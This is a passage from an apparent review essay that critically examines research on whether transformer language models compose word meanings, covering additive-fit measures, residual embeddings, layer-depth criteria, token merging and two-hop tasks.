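Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up*, applied the method to four transformers. They took 823,000 phrases from a collection of parsed English sentences and split each phrase in two according to its grammar. Unlike Andreas, they got the vector of each half by running that half through the transformer separately. They then tested six ways of predicting the final-layer vector of the phrase from the vectors $a$ and $b$ of its left and right halves.

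The raw scores barely separated good predictions from poor ones because these networks produce vectors that all point in similar directions. For one type of RoBERTa vector, the best predictor had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 with the real vector, but using the left half of the phrase as the prediction gave 0.9985. Liu and Neubig therefore divided the prediction's average distance from the real vector by its average distance from the vector of a random phrase. This error ratio is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for a prediction that is no closer to the right phrase than to a random one. The table gives the ratios for vectors averaged over all tokens of the phrase.

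| Predictor | Formula | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left half only | $a$ | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| right half only | $b$ | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| additive | $a + b$ | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| linear | $\alpha_1 a + \alpha_2 b$ | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| affine | $\alpha_1 a + \alpha_2 b + \beta$ | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| multilayer network | three layers | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

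The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are single numbers, the same for all phrases, and $\beta$ is a fixed vector. For one type of BERT vector, the weights were 12 for the left half and 20 for the right. Liu and Neubig conclude that the networks have a fairly predictable affine structure.

The second row of the table suggests a less interesting explanation. In BERT, the right half alone has an error ratio of 0.22, almost as low as the affine predictor's 0.21. English phrases tend to have short left halves and long right halves, as in "he" and "said he would be late", so the right half often contains most of the words. Suppose a network did no composing at all and gave each word a fixed vector, with all the vectors equally long and perpendicular to each other. If the right half has $k$ of the phrase's $m$ words, the cosine similarity between their averages is

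$$\cos = \sqrt{k/m}$$

This value is 0.95 for a right half with nine of the ten words, 0.71 for a right half with one of two, and 0.32 for a left half with one of ten. A network that only averaged its words would therefore produce much the same pattern.

Overlap would also explain why longer phrases fitted better. For averaged vectors from BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, phrase length correlated with fit at 0.71 to 0.79. People's ratings of how compositional a phrase is did not correlate significantly with its length.

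When a half has several words, a good fit doesn't show that the network treats the words separately. If "was not good" splits into "was" and "not good", the vector for "not good" may already contain the combined sentiment of the two words, and the predictor would only have to copy it.

The correction also changes the ranking of the predictors. For DeBERTa's vectors at the special token that marks the start of the text, the affine predictor had the highest raw similarity, 0.9997. After the correction, it had the worst error ratio, 0.94, and the left half alone had the best, 0.47.

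### Disagreement with human judgements

To compare the fit with human judgements, Liu and Neubig paired idioms with ordinary phrases of the same grammatical form and similar frequency, such as "devil's advocate" with "baker's town". Three people rated about 1,000 phrases on a scale from 1 (not compositional) to 3 (fully compositional). Across the networks and types of vector, the correlation between these ratings and the fit ranged from $-0.05$ to 0.19. RoBERTa's vectors at the start marker did best, but the fit was better for the ordinary phrase than for the idiom in only 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

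This is weaker than the correlation Andreas found, and phrase frequency may be one reason. Liu and Neubig note that in earlier collections of rated phrases, including the one Andreas used, more frequent phrases had higher ratings, so a measure that responded to frequency could appear to agree with people.

Liu and Neubig take the poor agreement as a sign that language models may not distinguish compositional phrases from idioms well. Or the fit may be the wrong measure. "Gravy train" shares as many words with its halves as "research project" does, so a measure that mostly reflects shared words can't separate them, however well the network represents their meanings.

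### Additive structure in classic and current embeddings

Researchers can reduce the influence of chance similarities by comparing the fit with the fit on shuffled data. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, did this for 2,458 sentences from dialogues, such as a request for an adventure film at a particular cinema. Annotators had labelled each sentence with three or four of 47 concepts, including "location", "theater name" and "genre". Guo and colleagues averaged the vectors of all sentences with the same combination of concepts, which gave 90 average vectors, and then solved

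$$AX \approx U$$

Each row of $A$ lists the concepts in one combination, $X$ contains one vector per concept, and $U$ contains the average vector for each combination. The test left out one combination at a time, added up the vectors of its concepts and compared the sum with that combination's actual average vector.

For SBERT, a small transformer that produces sentence vectors, the cosine similarity was 0.78 with the true labels and 0.49 with shuffled ones. An OpenAI embedding model had almost the same scores, and for Llama-2-7b the similarities were 0.94 and 0.82. In all three models, the correct combination was among the five nearest to the sum 52% to 59% of the time, compared with 4% to 5% after shuffling.

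As a classic example, they tested word2vec, a 2013 system that gives each word a fixed vector. They predicted a word's vector from its root and suffixes, for instance "weightily" from "weight", "-y" and "-ly". The predictions beat the shuffled baseline, but their similarity to the actual vectors was only 0.44.

The sentence results are better evidence of regularity than a high cosine alone, because the combinations were new. But the parts are concepts rather than words, so a vector for "theater name" can capture anything that sentences about cinemas have in common, including several words that the network has already combined. Averaging over about 27 sentences per combination also removes most of the detail in individual sentences.

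Guo and colleagues also tested BERT at several points in its training and concluded that its additive structure becomes stronger as training proceeds. The table adds the difference between the true and shuffled similarities, and an error ratio like Liu and Neubig's, $(1 - \text{true})/(1 - \text{shuffled})$.

| Training steps | True labels | Shuffled labels | Difference | Error ratio | Correct one among nearest five |
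|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.000 | 0.98 | 44% |
| 20,000 | 0.879 | 0.772 | 0.107 | 0.53 | 55% |
| 100,000 | 0.920 | 0.832 | 0.088 | 0.48 | 55% |
| 2,000,000 | 0.954 | 0.909 | 0.044 | 0.51 | 48% |

Between 20,000 and 2,000,000 training steps, the similarity rises from 0.879 to 0.954. But the shuffled score rises faster, so the gap between the two shrinks by more than half, while the error ratio hardly changes. The similarity seems to rise because the vectors have become more alike in general.

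The last column counts even more against the claim that training creates this structure. Before any training, the correct combination was among the nearest five 44% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. An untrained network has not learned any concepts, but its hidden states still contain information about which words occur, and sentences with the same concepts tend to share words. This suggests that word overlap accounts for much of the additive structure.

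### When a word always shifts the vector the same way

An additive representation has a simple geometric property. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, prove that a set of vectors is a sum of parts exactly when changing one part always moves the vector by the same amount, whatever the other parts are. For the four phrases, this would require

$$h_{\text{not good}} - h_{\text{good}} = h_{\text{not bad}} - h_{\text{bad}}$$

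In the example with three coordinates, the left side is $(0, -2, -1.41)$ and the right side is $(0, -2, 1.41)$. "Not" changes the second coordinate by the same amount both times, but it lowers the third coordinate for "good" and raises it for "bad". Additivity therefore fails in the third coordinate, which is the one that makes sentiment readable.

Trager and colleagues study networks that match images with text, and call the vectors of the parts "ideal words". Each ideal word is an average over the combinations in which the word appears, not the vector that the network produces for the word alone. Their aim is practical, since additive vectors let a classifier handle many combinations of colours and objects using one vector per colour and one per object.

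Additivity is also useful for generalisation. *Beyond Decodability* (2025), a study of vision networks, proves that networks with additive structure can generalise perfectly to new combinations from minimal training data. Networks trained from scratch often lacked this structure, even when linear probes could read the individual features. Probing can therefore succeed even when the additive fit is low, so a researcher who wants to predict how a network will treat new combinations has good reason to measure the fit.

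### Keeping what the words can't predict

Toneva, Mitchell and Wehbe (2022), in *Combining computational controls with natural text reveals new aspects of meaning composition*, wanted to find where the human brain represents "supra-word meaning", their term for meaning that goes beyond the individual words. For example, "Mary finished the apple" implies eating, although no word in the sentence mentions it.

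Researchers had already shown that the hidden states of language models predict recordings of brain activity. But hidden states contain plenty of information about individual words, so the words could explain these predictions. Toneva and colleagues removed the word information first. They took the hidden state $c_{t-1}$ of ELMo's left-to-right network after the word before position $t$, and predicted it from the word vectors of 25 consecutive words, up to and including the word at $t$:

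$$r_{t-1} = c_{t-1} - \hat g(w_{t-24}, \ldots, w_t)$$

The function $\hat g$ is a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The residual $r_{t-1}$ is the supra-word embedding. The method resembles conditional probing but needs no linguistic label.

They then used the full hidden state and the residual to predict the brain activity of people reading a chapter of a Harry Potter novel one word at a time. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow every few seconds. In fMRI data from nine participants, the full hidden state predicted activity in all eight brain regions they examined, while the residual predicted significant activity only in the front and back parts of the temporal lobes. The residual also predicted temporal lobe activity in tests with a different language model, GPT-2, and with six other people who watched a film, though in those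 tests it predicted activity in a few other regions too.

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields of neurons in much finer time steps. Toneva and colleagues recorded eight participants with 306 sensors and used 20 time windows after each word, giving 6,120 sensor-time combinations. According to the supplement to *Combining computational controls with natural text reveals aspects of meaning composition*, the published version of the paper, the full hidden state predicted 1,636 to 5,100 of these combinations per participant, and the residual predicted 0 to 21.

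The MEG result shows the problem with treating a hidden state as a stand-in for context. The full hidden state predicted MEG recordings, so a researcher who tested only that state could have concluded that the recordings reflect composed meaning. Hardly any of this predictive success remained after the regression removed the linear word information.

Toneva and colleagues suggest that the brain may maintain composed meaning by a mechanism that MEG can't detect. The reviewers objected to basing so much on a null result from eight people. One of them noted, in Nature Computational Science's *Peer Review Information*, that the full hidden state seemed to predict activity within 25 milliseconds of a word's appearance, which is implausibly early for a response to that word. Toneva and colleagues attribute early effects to continued processing of the previous word and anticipation of the next.

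### What the reviewers couldn't identify

The reviewers mainly questioned what the residual contains. The first version's introduction listed several kinds of supra-word meaning, but nobody had shown that the residual represented any of them. Katrin Erk, one of the reviewers, wrote that the experiments had shown only that some vector, which she called "XYZ", predicted fMRI and not MEG. Another reviewer asked for a test on phrases that people had annotated for implied meaning.

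Toneva and colleagues responded by distinguishing supra-word meaning from the supra-word embedding that might capture it. They also argued that listing what the residual contains wouldn't show which part predicts the brain recordings. To find out, a researcher would have to remove each linguistic property from the residual in turn and check whether the predictions got worse. Erk accepted the revised paper and considered this use of residuals an important contribution. The link between the residual and the linguistic examples remained a hypothesis.

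### Word information that survives the regression

Linear regression on word vectors removes only the part of a hidden state that is linear in those vectors. Suppose one coordinate $x$ of the word vector is $+1$ for "good", $-1$ for "bad" and 0 for "chair", and the network computes $x^2$, which is 1 for emotional words and 0 for neutral ones. If the three words are equally common, the best linear prediction of $x^2$ from $x$ is a constant, $2/3$. The residual is then $1/3$ for "good" and "bad" and $-2/3$ for "chair", so it still identifies emotional words perfectly, even though being emotional is a property of single words.

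Toneva and colleagues acknowledge that ELMo could transform a word nonlinearly without using any context, and that their method might leave the result in the residual. They checked that the residual doesn't depend strongly on any one word, but they again used linear weights, so the check would miss the example above. TRE avoids the problem because the optimiser can choose any vector for each word.

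Some linear word information may also remain in the residual. GPT-2's vectors have 768 coordinates, so 25 words give the regression 19,200 inputs, while the chapter has only 5,176 words. Ridge regression handles this by shrinking the weights. If it gives a word 90% of its true weight, the other 10% of the word's contribution stays in the residual.

### Composed information that disappears

The regression can also remove too much. It has separate weights for each position, so "Mary" can contribute one vector when it is four words back and another when it is two words back. That may be enough to remove the difference between "John gives Mary an apple" and "Mary gives John an apple", which Toneva and colleagues list as an example of supra-word meaning.

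Including the next word in the regression also risks removing composed information from the residual. After "the capital of France is", a network may have combined several words to predict "Paris". If "Paris" comes next, the regression can use the vector for "Paris" to account for this part of the hidden state, removing it from the residual.

A feature that depends on two words may lose its most useful part when we subtract the contributions of the individual words, even if the network has computed the feature. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 when a text contains both "social" and "security" and 0 otherwise, and all four combinations are equally common. Let $x$ and $y$ be 1 when "social" and "security" are present, respectively, and 0 otherwise. The best additive prediction of the neuron's output is then $0.5x + 0.5y - 0.25$.

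| Words present | Neuron | Additive prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| only "social" | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| only "security" | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The residual is the same for a text about social security and a text with neither "social" nor "security", so a probe on the residual alone couldn't distinguish them, although the neuron does so perfectly.

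Word frequencies also affect the residual. If 10% of the phrases contain "not", the best linear prediction of $an$ is $0.8a$. The residual is then 0.2 for "good" and $-0.2$ for "bad", but $-1.8$ for "not good" and 1.8 for "not bad". The negated phrases account for 90% of its variance. In the balanced data, the residual equals $an$ for every phrase. The same network can therefore appear to have more or less composed meaning depending on the texts.

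### Idioms, noise and position

Another reviewer of Toneva and colleagues' paper observed that no linear function predicts the meaning of either "two hundred" or "kick the bucket", but for different reasons. Anyone who knows how numbers work can calculate the meaning of "two hundred", while "kick the bucket" has to be learned as a unit, yet both would contribute to the residual.

Whether the vector for "two hundred" equals the sum of the vectors for "two" and "hundred" depends on how the network represents numbers. If a coordinate stores the number itself, addition fails because 2 + 100 is 102, not 200. If it stores the base-10 logarithm, addition works exactly, because the logarithms of 2 and 100 (about 0.3 and 2) add up to the logarithm of 200 (about 2.3). The residual therefore depends on the network's number format as much as on the meaning of the phrase.

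Idioms can also distort the residuals of ordinary phrases. Trager and colleagues discuss combinations of three colours and two objects, including "green house", which can suggest a building for plants. Suppose this special meaning adds a vector $e$ to "green house", and the other five phrases are exact sums of their parts. Averaging adds part of $e$ to the vectors for "green" and "house". Only $e/3$ remains in the residual of "green house", while "green bike", which has no special meaning, gets a residual of $-e/3$. Trager and colleagues note that a researcher can give the exceptional combination less weight, but this requires identifying it beforehand.

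The rest of the residual may have nothing to do with meaning. It can include noise and effects of a word's position in the text that the regression doesn't capture. Toneva and colleagues' fMRI results show that their residual contains more than noise, since noise wouldn't predict activity in new recordings. But nonlinear information about single words, left in the residual, could also predict brain activity.

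### Which reading fits a feature that needs several words?

For labels that involve an interaction, a linear probe needs the residual. Write the hidden state as an additive part plus a residual, $h = \sum_i u_i + r$, where $u_i$ is the vector for word $i$. A probe with weights $w$ and offset $b$ then gives the score

$$w \cdot h + b = \sum_i w \cdot u_i + w \cdot r + b$$

The first term on the right is a sum of word scores, which gets at most 75% of the balanced phrases right, so any accuracy above that must come from $w \cdot r$. This conclusion requires a free vector for every word, as in TRE, because Toneva and colleagues' regression can leave word information in $r$.

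The residual is therefore a better match than the fit for the idea of a feature that needs several words, if "needs" means that no sum of word scores is enough. The residual is unnecessary for additive labels such as "social security". A large residual is also not sufficient evidence of a multi-word feature, because it may contain only noise or idioms.

A researcher could separate regular composition from noise and stored phrases by testing whether a rule predicts the residuals of new combinations. The rule could be that "not" reverses one direction in the adjective's vector. If a direction fitted on "good", "bad" and "superb" also predicts the residual of "not sublime", neither noise nor a stored phrase is a likely explanation. This test combines the two readings by first subtracting the additive part and then measuring how well a restricted composition function fits the remainder.

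Liu and Neubig's multilayer network comes closest to such a test, because it could learn interactions that the affine predictor can't represent, and they tested it on phrases outside the training set. It did slightly worse than the affine predictor on three of the four averaged representations. That may just mean the network trained poorly, and Liu and Neubig don't claim it was the best possible. Most of their phrases also involve no negation or similar interaction, so even a well-trained network might have done little better on average.

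## At which layer are words combined, and does the network use the result?

A transformer starts from word vectors, which contain no context, and adds context layer by layer. This suggests a simple criterion. A feature is lexical if a probe can read it from the word vectors, and compositional if it becomes readable only at a later layer. Write $A_\ell$ for the accuracy of a probe on the hidden states after layer $\ell$ (with $\ell = 0$ for the word vectors) and $\alpha$ for the accuracy that counts as success. The feature's depth is then

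$$\ell^* = \min\{\ell : A_\ell \ge \alpha\}$$

and the feature is lexical if $\ell^* = 0$.

The criterion is easy to apply because it needs no specially written sentences. It also fits the way a network computes, since a network has to finish combining "not" with "good" before it can combine the result with the rest of the sentence.

However, the layer at which a feature appears depends on the accuracy cut-off. Suppose a probe is 70% accurate on the word vectors and 78%, 86% and 91% accurate after the first three layers. With a cut-off of 75%, the feature appears at layer 1, with 90% it appears at layer 3, and with 65% it is lexical. The shape of the curve also depends on the baseline. Hewitt and colleagues found that part-of-speech information persisted into much deeper layers when they conditioned on the word vectors.

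### Why a feature can appear late without any combining

Klafka and Ettinger's probes could often predict from the hidden state at a verb whether the verb's subject was plural, although the subject noun alone determines this. Under the depth criterion, plurality would be lexical at the noun but compositional at the verb, where a probe can decode it only after attention has copied it from the noun.

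A network can also re-encode a single word. Suppose the word vectors of the numbers one to eight record only their size, in one coordinate. A linear probe can then only pick a threshold, and the best threshold identifies even numbers with 62.5% accuracy. If an MLP in layer 10 adds a coordinate for evenness, the accuracy rises to 100%. The feature appears at layer 10 without any contribution from other words, because the MLP processes each position separately.

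Real combinations can appear much earlier than that. Busigin and Pinter found that a single attention output in the second layer supplied over half of what a model needed to join two pieces of a word. The combined meaning of "not good" might therefore become readable at an earlier layer than the evenness of "six". The layer where a feature becomes linearly readable shows how much processing came before it, but much of that processing may have involved only one word.

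### Wording against meaning

A different way to use depth is to ask at which layer meaning starts to matter more than wording. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* tests this with triplets: an anchor text $a$, a paraphrase $p$ with the same meaning, and a distractor $d$ that shares many words with the anchor but means something else. "The dog bit the man", "the man was bitten by the dog" and "the man bit the dog" would be an example. At each layer, the test represents a text by its last hidden state or by the average of all its hidden states, scales the vectors to length 1 and measures the distances between them. A layer passes on a triplet if

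$$\text{dist}(a,p) < \min\{\text{dist}(a,d),\ \text{dist}(p,d)\}$$

If the three distances were random, a layer would pass a third of the time. Averaged word vectors always fail on the example with the dog, because the anchor and the distractor have the same average.

The tests covered Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, with and without instruction tuning, and two embedding models, which are trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Distractors caused errors throughout the networks, though less often in the later layers. With averaged hidden states, performance typically dipped in the middle layers and then recovered. Instruction tuning made little difference in the first half of the network but helped in the second. The embedding models were nearly perfect on one dataset, where the distractor usually names a different person or place. On the other dataset, they did well when the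 main object of a description changed but struggled when only a colour, a size or the roles of two objects changed.

The paper's probes were also worst at recovering individual tokens in the middle layers. These probes apply a linear map to the hidden state and pick the token whose word vector is closest in direction to the result. Their accuracy improved somewhat in later layers, then fell again near the output.

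Scores on classification, retrieval and sentence similarity were often low at about 40% to 60% of the network's depth, although one might expect semantic information to increase there as token information declines. The paper is inconsistent about this dip, describing the semantic signal as degrading in its abstract and as nearly constant in its conclusion. However, reranking scores hardly changed with depth, and the embedding models' scores stayed flat or rose slowly in the middle.

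Wording causes the most errors where tokens are hardest to recover. This could happen if, for example, a hidden state at "Paris" lost the information that separates "Paris" from "Rome" but still recorded that the word names a European capital. The token probe would then fail, while two sentences with mostly the same words would still have similar vectors.

A layer can also fail a triplet even though its hidden states encode the meaning. Suppose the anchor and the paraphrase differ by 3 in a coordinate that reflects wording, while the anchor and the distractor differ by 1 in a coordinate that reflects meaning. Distance counts every difference between two vectors, so the distractor is closer and the layer fails. A linear probe can ignore most of those differences, and one that used only the second coordinate would separate the meanings perfectly.

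### Linear and nonlinear dimension

Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, measured the hidden states of whole datasets instead of single features. They generated 17-word sentences with 12 open slots for words such as a job, a colour or an animal, and each slot had 50 possible words. In one dataset, they chose every word independently. In the others, they tied two, three or four neighbouring slots together, leaving six, four or three independent choices. They call the first dataset the most compositional because its sentences express the most meanings with the same vocabulary.

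They then measured two kinds of dimension at each layer. The linear dimension is the number of perpendicular directions needed to capture 99% of the variance. The nonlinear dimension is the number of values needed to specify a point on the surface where the data lie. Points on a circle have a linear dimension of 2 but a nonlinear dimension of 1, because one angle specifies each point. To estimate the nonlinear dimension $I$, Lee and colleagues took the distance from each point to its second-nearest neighbour and divided it by the distance to its nearest. The ratio $\mu$ follows the distribution

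$$F(\mu) = 1 - \mu^{-I}$$

so its median is $2^{1/I}$. This is 2 for a curve and only 1.07 for a ten-dimensional surface, where the two neighbours are almost equally far away.

The nonlinear dimension stayed in the tens regardless of the model's size, while the linear dimension grew in proportion to the length of the hidden state and reached the thousands. Both were higher for datasets with more independent choices. Shuffling the words of each sentence sharply lowered the nonlinear dimension and raised the linear one. In eight of the nine models, the linear dimension rose with the dataset's compressed size, a rough measure of how varied the wording is. The correlation was 0.86 or more in seven models and 0.47 in another, but $-0.50$ in the 160-million-parameter Pythia. The nonlinear dimension had no significant correlation with compressed size in any model. Lee and colleagues conclude that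 linear dimension reflects form and nonlinear dimension reflects meaning.

The ordering of the datasets is weak evidence that a network combines words, because a sum of 12 separate word vectors also has more freely varying parts when the words are independent. The effect of shuffling is more relevant because it depends on training. It appeared after about 1,000 training steps, around the time the models' scores on language benchmarks began to rise. But as in other tests with shuffled text, the models may be responding to unfamiliar input rather than to the loss of meaning.

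The datasets had the same order at every layer, so the results don't identify a layer at which words combine. They also don't imply that linear probes can only find superficial features, since a linear probe can separate the top of a circle from the bottom even though the circle is curved.

### Trees with known hidden variables

With natural text, nobody knows which intermediate results a network should compute. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, avoided this problem by generating text from an artificial grammar. A starting symbol expands into two or three symbols, each of these expands again, and a third round of expansions produces a sentence of 8 to 27 tokens. Each level has 8 symbols, and each symbol has 2 random rules for expanding into pairs and 16 for expanding into triples. The transformers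 learned to predict the last token of each sentence from the preceding ones. They never received the hidden symbols, but Parley knew them and could check the probes against them.

The difficulty is that a group of tokens can look like something it isn't. The last three tokens may come from one triple, or the last two may be a pair that happens to follow the end of another group. Parley calculated how well a network can predict the last token from the two before it. If it knows that the sentence ends in a triple, its average loss is about

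$$\ln(vf) = \ln 2 = 0.69$$

where $v = 8$ is the number of symbols and $f = 1/4$ is the share of possible groups that the grammar allows. This corresponds to two equally likely candidates. If it can't tell triples from pairs, the loss is about

$$\ln(vf) + (1-f)\ln 2 = 1.21$$

or 3.4 candidates. In training, the loss levelled off near the higher value, then near the lower one, and then at two further levels as the network began to use more distant tokens.

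Linear probes explained these plateaus. On test sentences made entirely of triples, the loss reached the lower value once a probe could read the hidden symbol above the triple before the last one. The next drop came when a probe could also read the symbol above the triple before that, and the final drop when it could read a symbol two levels up, which covers nine tokens. A single direction for telltale tokens could hardly account for this last result, because in these sentences each symbol at that level can produce $16 \times 16^3 = 65{,}536$ different strings, while a sum of scores has only 72 scores per symbol, one for each token at each position.

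In two networks trained on the same grammar, the symbol covering nine tokens was linearly readable from about the middle layer on, which was layer 3 of 6 in one and layer 6 of 12 in the other. When all training sentences had the same tree, with each layer a three-layer network could make the best possible prediction for one more level of the grammar. When the trees varied, a network built up the hidden symbols in the first half of its layers and refined its prediction in the second half. Parley could not get three-layer networks to learn the varying trees fully.

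So even when a feature certainly depends on many tokens, the layer where it appears varies with the network and its training. The order in which features appear is more informative, at least within one network. But the grammar is far simpler than English, and its symbols have no meanings that a network could store with individual words.

### Merging tokens inside the network

In Parley's networks, a hidden symbol became readable at the stage of training when predictions that require it improved. This suggests that the networks used the symbol, but a feature can be readable without affecting the output, as is probably true of the XOR of "Alice" and "not" in LLaMA-2-13B. To test whether a network uses a feature, researchers change the hidden states and measure the effect on the output.

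Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, merged the hidden states of tokens that belong to the same word or phrase. They reasoned that if a network already treats a word as a unit at some layer, replacing the hidden states of its tokens with one vector should do little harm to performance. They merged the states in four ways: taking the average, the sum, the largest value of each coordinate, or the last token's state alone. The main task was to name a word from its definition, for instance "dog" from a description of a domesticated mammal that barks. They tested each model only on definitions it had already answered correctly, which were 7% to 25% of the total, depending on the model.

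The table shows the percentage of these correct answers that the models lost when words were merged. The number before each slash is the loss when the pieces were averaged, and the number after it is the loss when only the last piece was kept.

| Model | Average share of positions removed | First layer | 25% depth | 75% depth | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-large | 3% | 9.2 / 23.1 | 4.9 / 19.4 | 2.6 / 6.3 | 0.1 / 0.8 |
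| Qwen-3B | 3% | 12.3 / 14.9 | 8.6 / 17.9 | 4.0 / 5.3 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Gemma-2B | 9% | 23.5 / 98.5 | 16.2 / 88.5 | 31.0 / 62.7 | 10.6 / 8.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 10% | 25.0 / 100.0 | 5.9 / 94.6 | 3.4 / 60.4 | 1.8 / 8.4 |

Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that networks compose meaning across many layers rather than in any single one. They propose that merging two vectors is harmless if they contain much the same information, but that tokenizers produce neighbouring tokens that share little information, so a network needs many layers to integrate them.

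They also write that keeping only the last piece loses over 90% of answers in early layers "across models". That holds for Llama3-8B and, at the first layer, for Gemma-2B, but GPT2-large and Qwen-3B lost less than a quarter of their answers. Those two models had only about 3% of their positions removed, so many definitions probably contained little to merge. The evidence that larger models are more fragile is also mixed. At 25% depth, Qwen-3B lost 13.6% on average and Qwen-1.5B lost 10.0%, but Llama-8B was more robust than Llama-3B.

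The damage shrinks towards the output partly because the model produces its answer at the last position, and the vectors at earlier positions can affect that answer only through the remaining attention layers. Changing those vectors at the last layer therefore does almost no damage, whether or not the network has finished combining the words.

### Is the damage only unfamiliarity?

A merged vector is unlike anything in the network's training, so the network might fail for that reason alone. Aljaafari and colleagues ran three controls on models they had fine-tuned for the task. In the first, they rescaled the merged vectors to normal length. In the second, they merged random groups of tokens instead of words. In the third, they repeated the merged vector so that the text kept its original number of positions. The table gives accuracy in percent at 25% depth, averaged over the four ways of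 merging.

| Change to the hidden states | Gemma-2B | Llama3-3B | GPT2-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| words merged | 67.4 | 68.9 | 92.3 |
| words merged and rescaled | 58.5 | 67.1 | 95.0 |
| random groups merged | 23.8 | 39.0 | 37.0 |
| words merged, vector repeated | 21.2 | 3.0 | 9.7 |

Rescaling made little difference except in Gemma-2B, so abnormal vector lengths don't explain most of the damage. Merging random groups did far more harm than merging words. Aljaafari and colleagues take this as proof that the damage reflects linguistic structure rather than unfamiliar vectors.

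In the last row, however, repeating a merged vector cut GPT2-large's accuracy from 92.3% to 9.7%, even though repetition removes no information beyond what merging had already removed. This additional 82.6-point loss must come from the unfamiliar arrangement. If arrangement alone can reduce accuracy that much, the smaller losses from ordinary merging could also be largely due to unfamiliarity.

The comparison with random groups is still useful because it shows that the pieces of a word are easier to merge than unrelated tokens. This could be because the network has begun to treat words as units, or because neighbouring positions contain similar information. In the second case, merging "blood" with "pressure" might be no easier than merging two neighbouring words that don't form a phrase.

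### Two-hop questions with and without a middle step

Instead of damaging the hidden states, a researcher can look for an intermediate result that the network would need if it solved a task in steps. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, used 18 tasks of the form

$$y = g(f(x))$$

In one task, the model must give the birth year of a film's director. The function $f$ maps "Cape Fear" to Martin Scorsese, and $g$ maps Martin Scorsese to 1942. In another task, the model must give the Spanish translation of a word's opposite, so "bogus" leads to "authentic" and then to "auténtico". The prompt contains ten example inputs with their answers but doesn't describe the steps.

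A model can often do two steps separately but fail to combine them. Among examples where it could do both steps, Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters failed on the combination 20% to 100% of the time, depending on the task. On four of the tasks, the failure rate fell from 72% to 39% as Llama models grew from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate text, did better, but OpenAI's o4-mini still failed 18% of the time.

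Khandelwal and Pavlick then examined the cases in which the model succeeded. They used the logit lens, which applies the network's output weights to a hidden state from an earlier layer and ranks all tokens by the result. At each layer, the middle answer scores 1 if it ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on. They took its highest score over all layers as a sign of step-by-step processing.

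When the task was to give a word's antonym in Spanish, nearly every correct answer showed a clear trace of the English antonym. When the task was to give a director's year of birth, almost no correct answers showed a trace of the director. In 82% of all examples, the intermediate answer either ranked first or second at some layer (a score of at least 0.5) or never reached the top ten (a score below 0.1). Across tasks, the strength of the trace explained only 22% of the variation in accuracy. The network can therefore answer correctly without a readable intermediate answer, and many wrong answers do show one.

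The type of task better predicted the strength of the trace. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested whether one fixed shift leads from the input's word vector to the vector that the output layer uses for the answer. The better such a shift worked, the weaker the trace of the middle answer. This relationship explained 65% of the variance in this model and an average of 66% across the models they tested. They suggest that networks directly compute what their vectors already represent well and otherwise go through the steps. The result for the main model rests on only 12 tasks because the model solved too few examples of the other six.

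A network may compute the middle step even when the logit lens shows no trace of it. The lens detects only information already in the format of the output layer, and a trained probe might find Scorsese in another direction. Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results with a different decoding method, and they report that interventions on the middle answers also support their account.

The antonym task also shows that a feature can become readable only partway through the network without combining several input words. The opposite of "bogus" depends on "bogus" alone, although the examples in the prompt indicate that the task is to find opposites. A researcher who used depth to identify compositional features would wrongly count "authentic" as one.

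### Good probes and failed tasks

If a network can have an intermediate result and still fail, its answers and its hidden states may support opposite conclusions. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) compared the two on three datasets, using 12 models from four families: Llama 2, CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma 2.

AddOne tests whether adding an adjective preserves an inference. Someone who set a new record set a record, but an alleged thief may not be a thief. PLANE tests whether an adjective carries over to a broader category, as it does from "red car" to "red vehicle" but not from "small elephant" to "small animal". CompComb has 45 sets of words, such as "coat", "trenchcoat" and "turncoat", and tests which of the two longer words is closer in meaning to the short one.

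The quality of the models' answers varied widely. On AddOne, the base version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters had an F1 score of 77.97, and its instruction-tuned version had 18.01. No model exceeded 42.67 on PLANE, and accuracy on CompComb ranged from 45.19% to 95.56%. By contrast, linear probes on every fifth layer beat a random baseline in all the models for AddOne and PLANE, and usually did best in the intermediate layers. For CompComb, Dhar and colleagues compared cosine similarities, and this method also did better than chance. They conclude that the models reliably represent how adjectives and nouns combine but don't reliably use this information in their answers.

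Many of the scores may say more about the way the models answered than about what they could infer. The F1 score here is an average over both answers, weighted by how common each is. If a share $p$ of the examples have the more common answer, a model that always gives that answer scores

$$\frac{2p^2}{1+p}$$

A model that always gives the same answer scores exactly 33.33% when the two answers are equally common, and five of the 12 models got this score on PLANE. Three models scored 78.49 on AddOne, which is what a constant answer would score if about 85% of the examples had the same label. At that share, tossing a coin would score about 57, so a model that scored 18.01 mostly gave the rarer answer. Such a model may have the relevant information and still respond badly to the prompt, so its failure on the task is poor evidence that its hidden states lack the feature.

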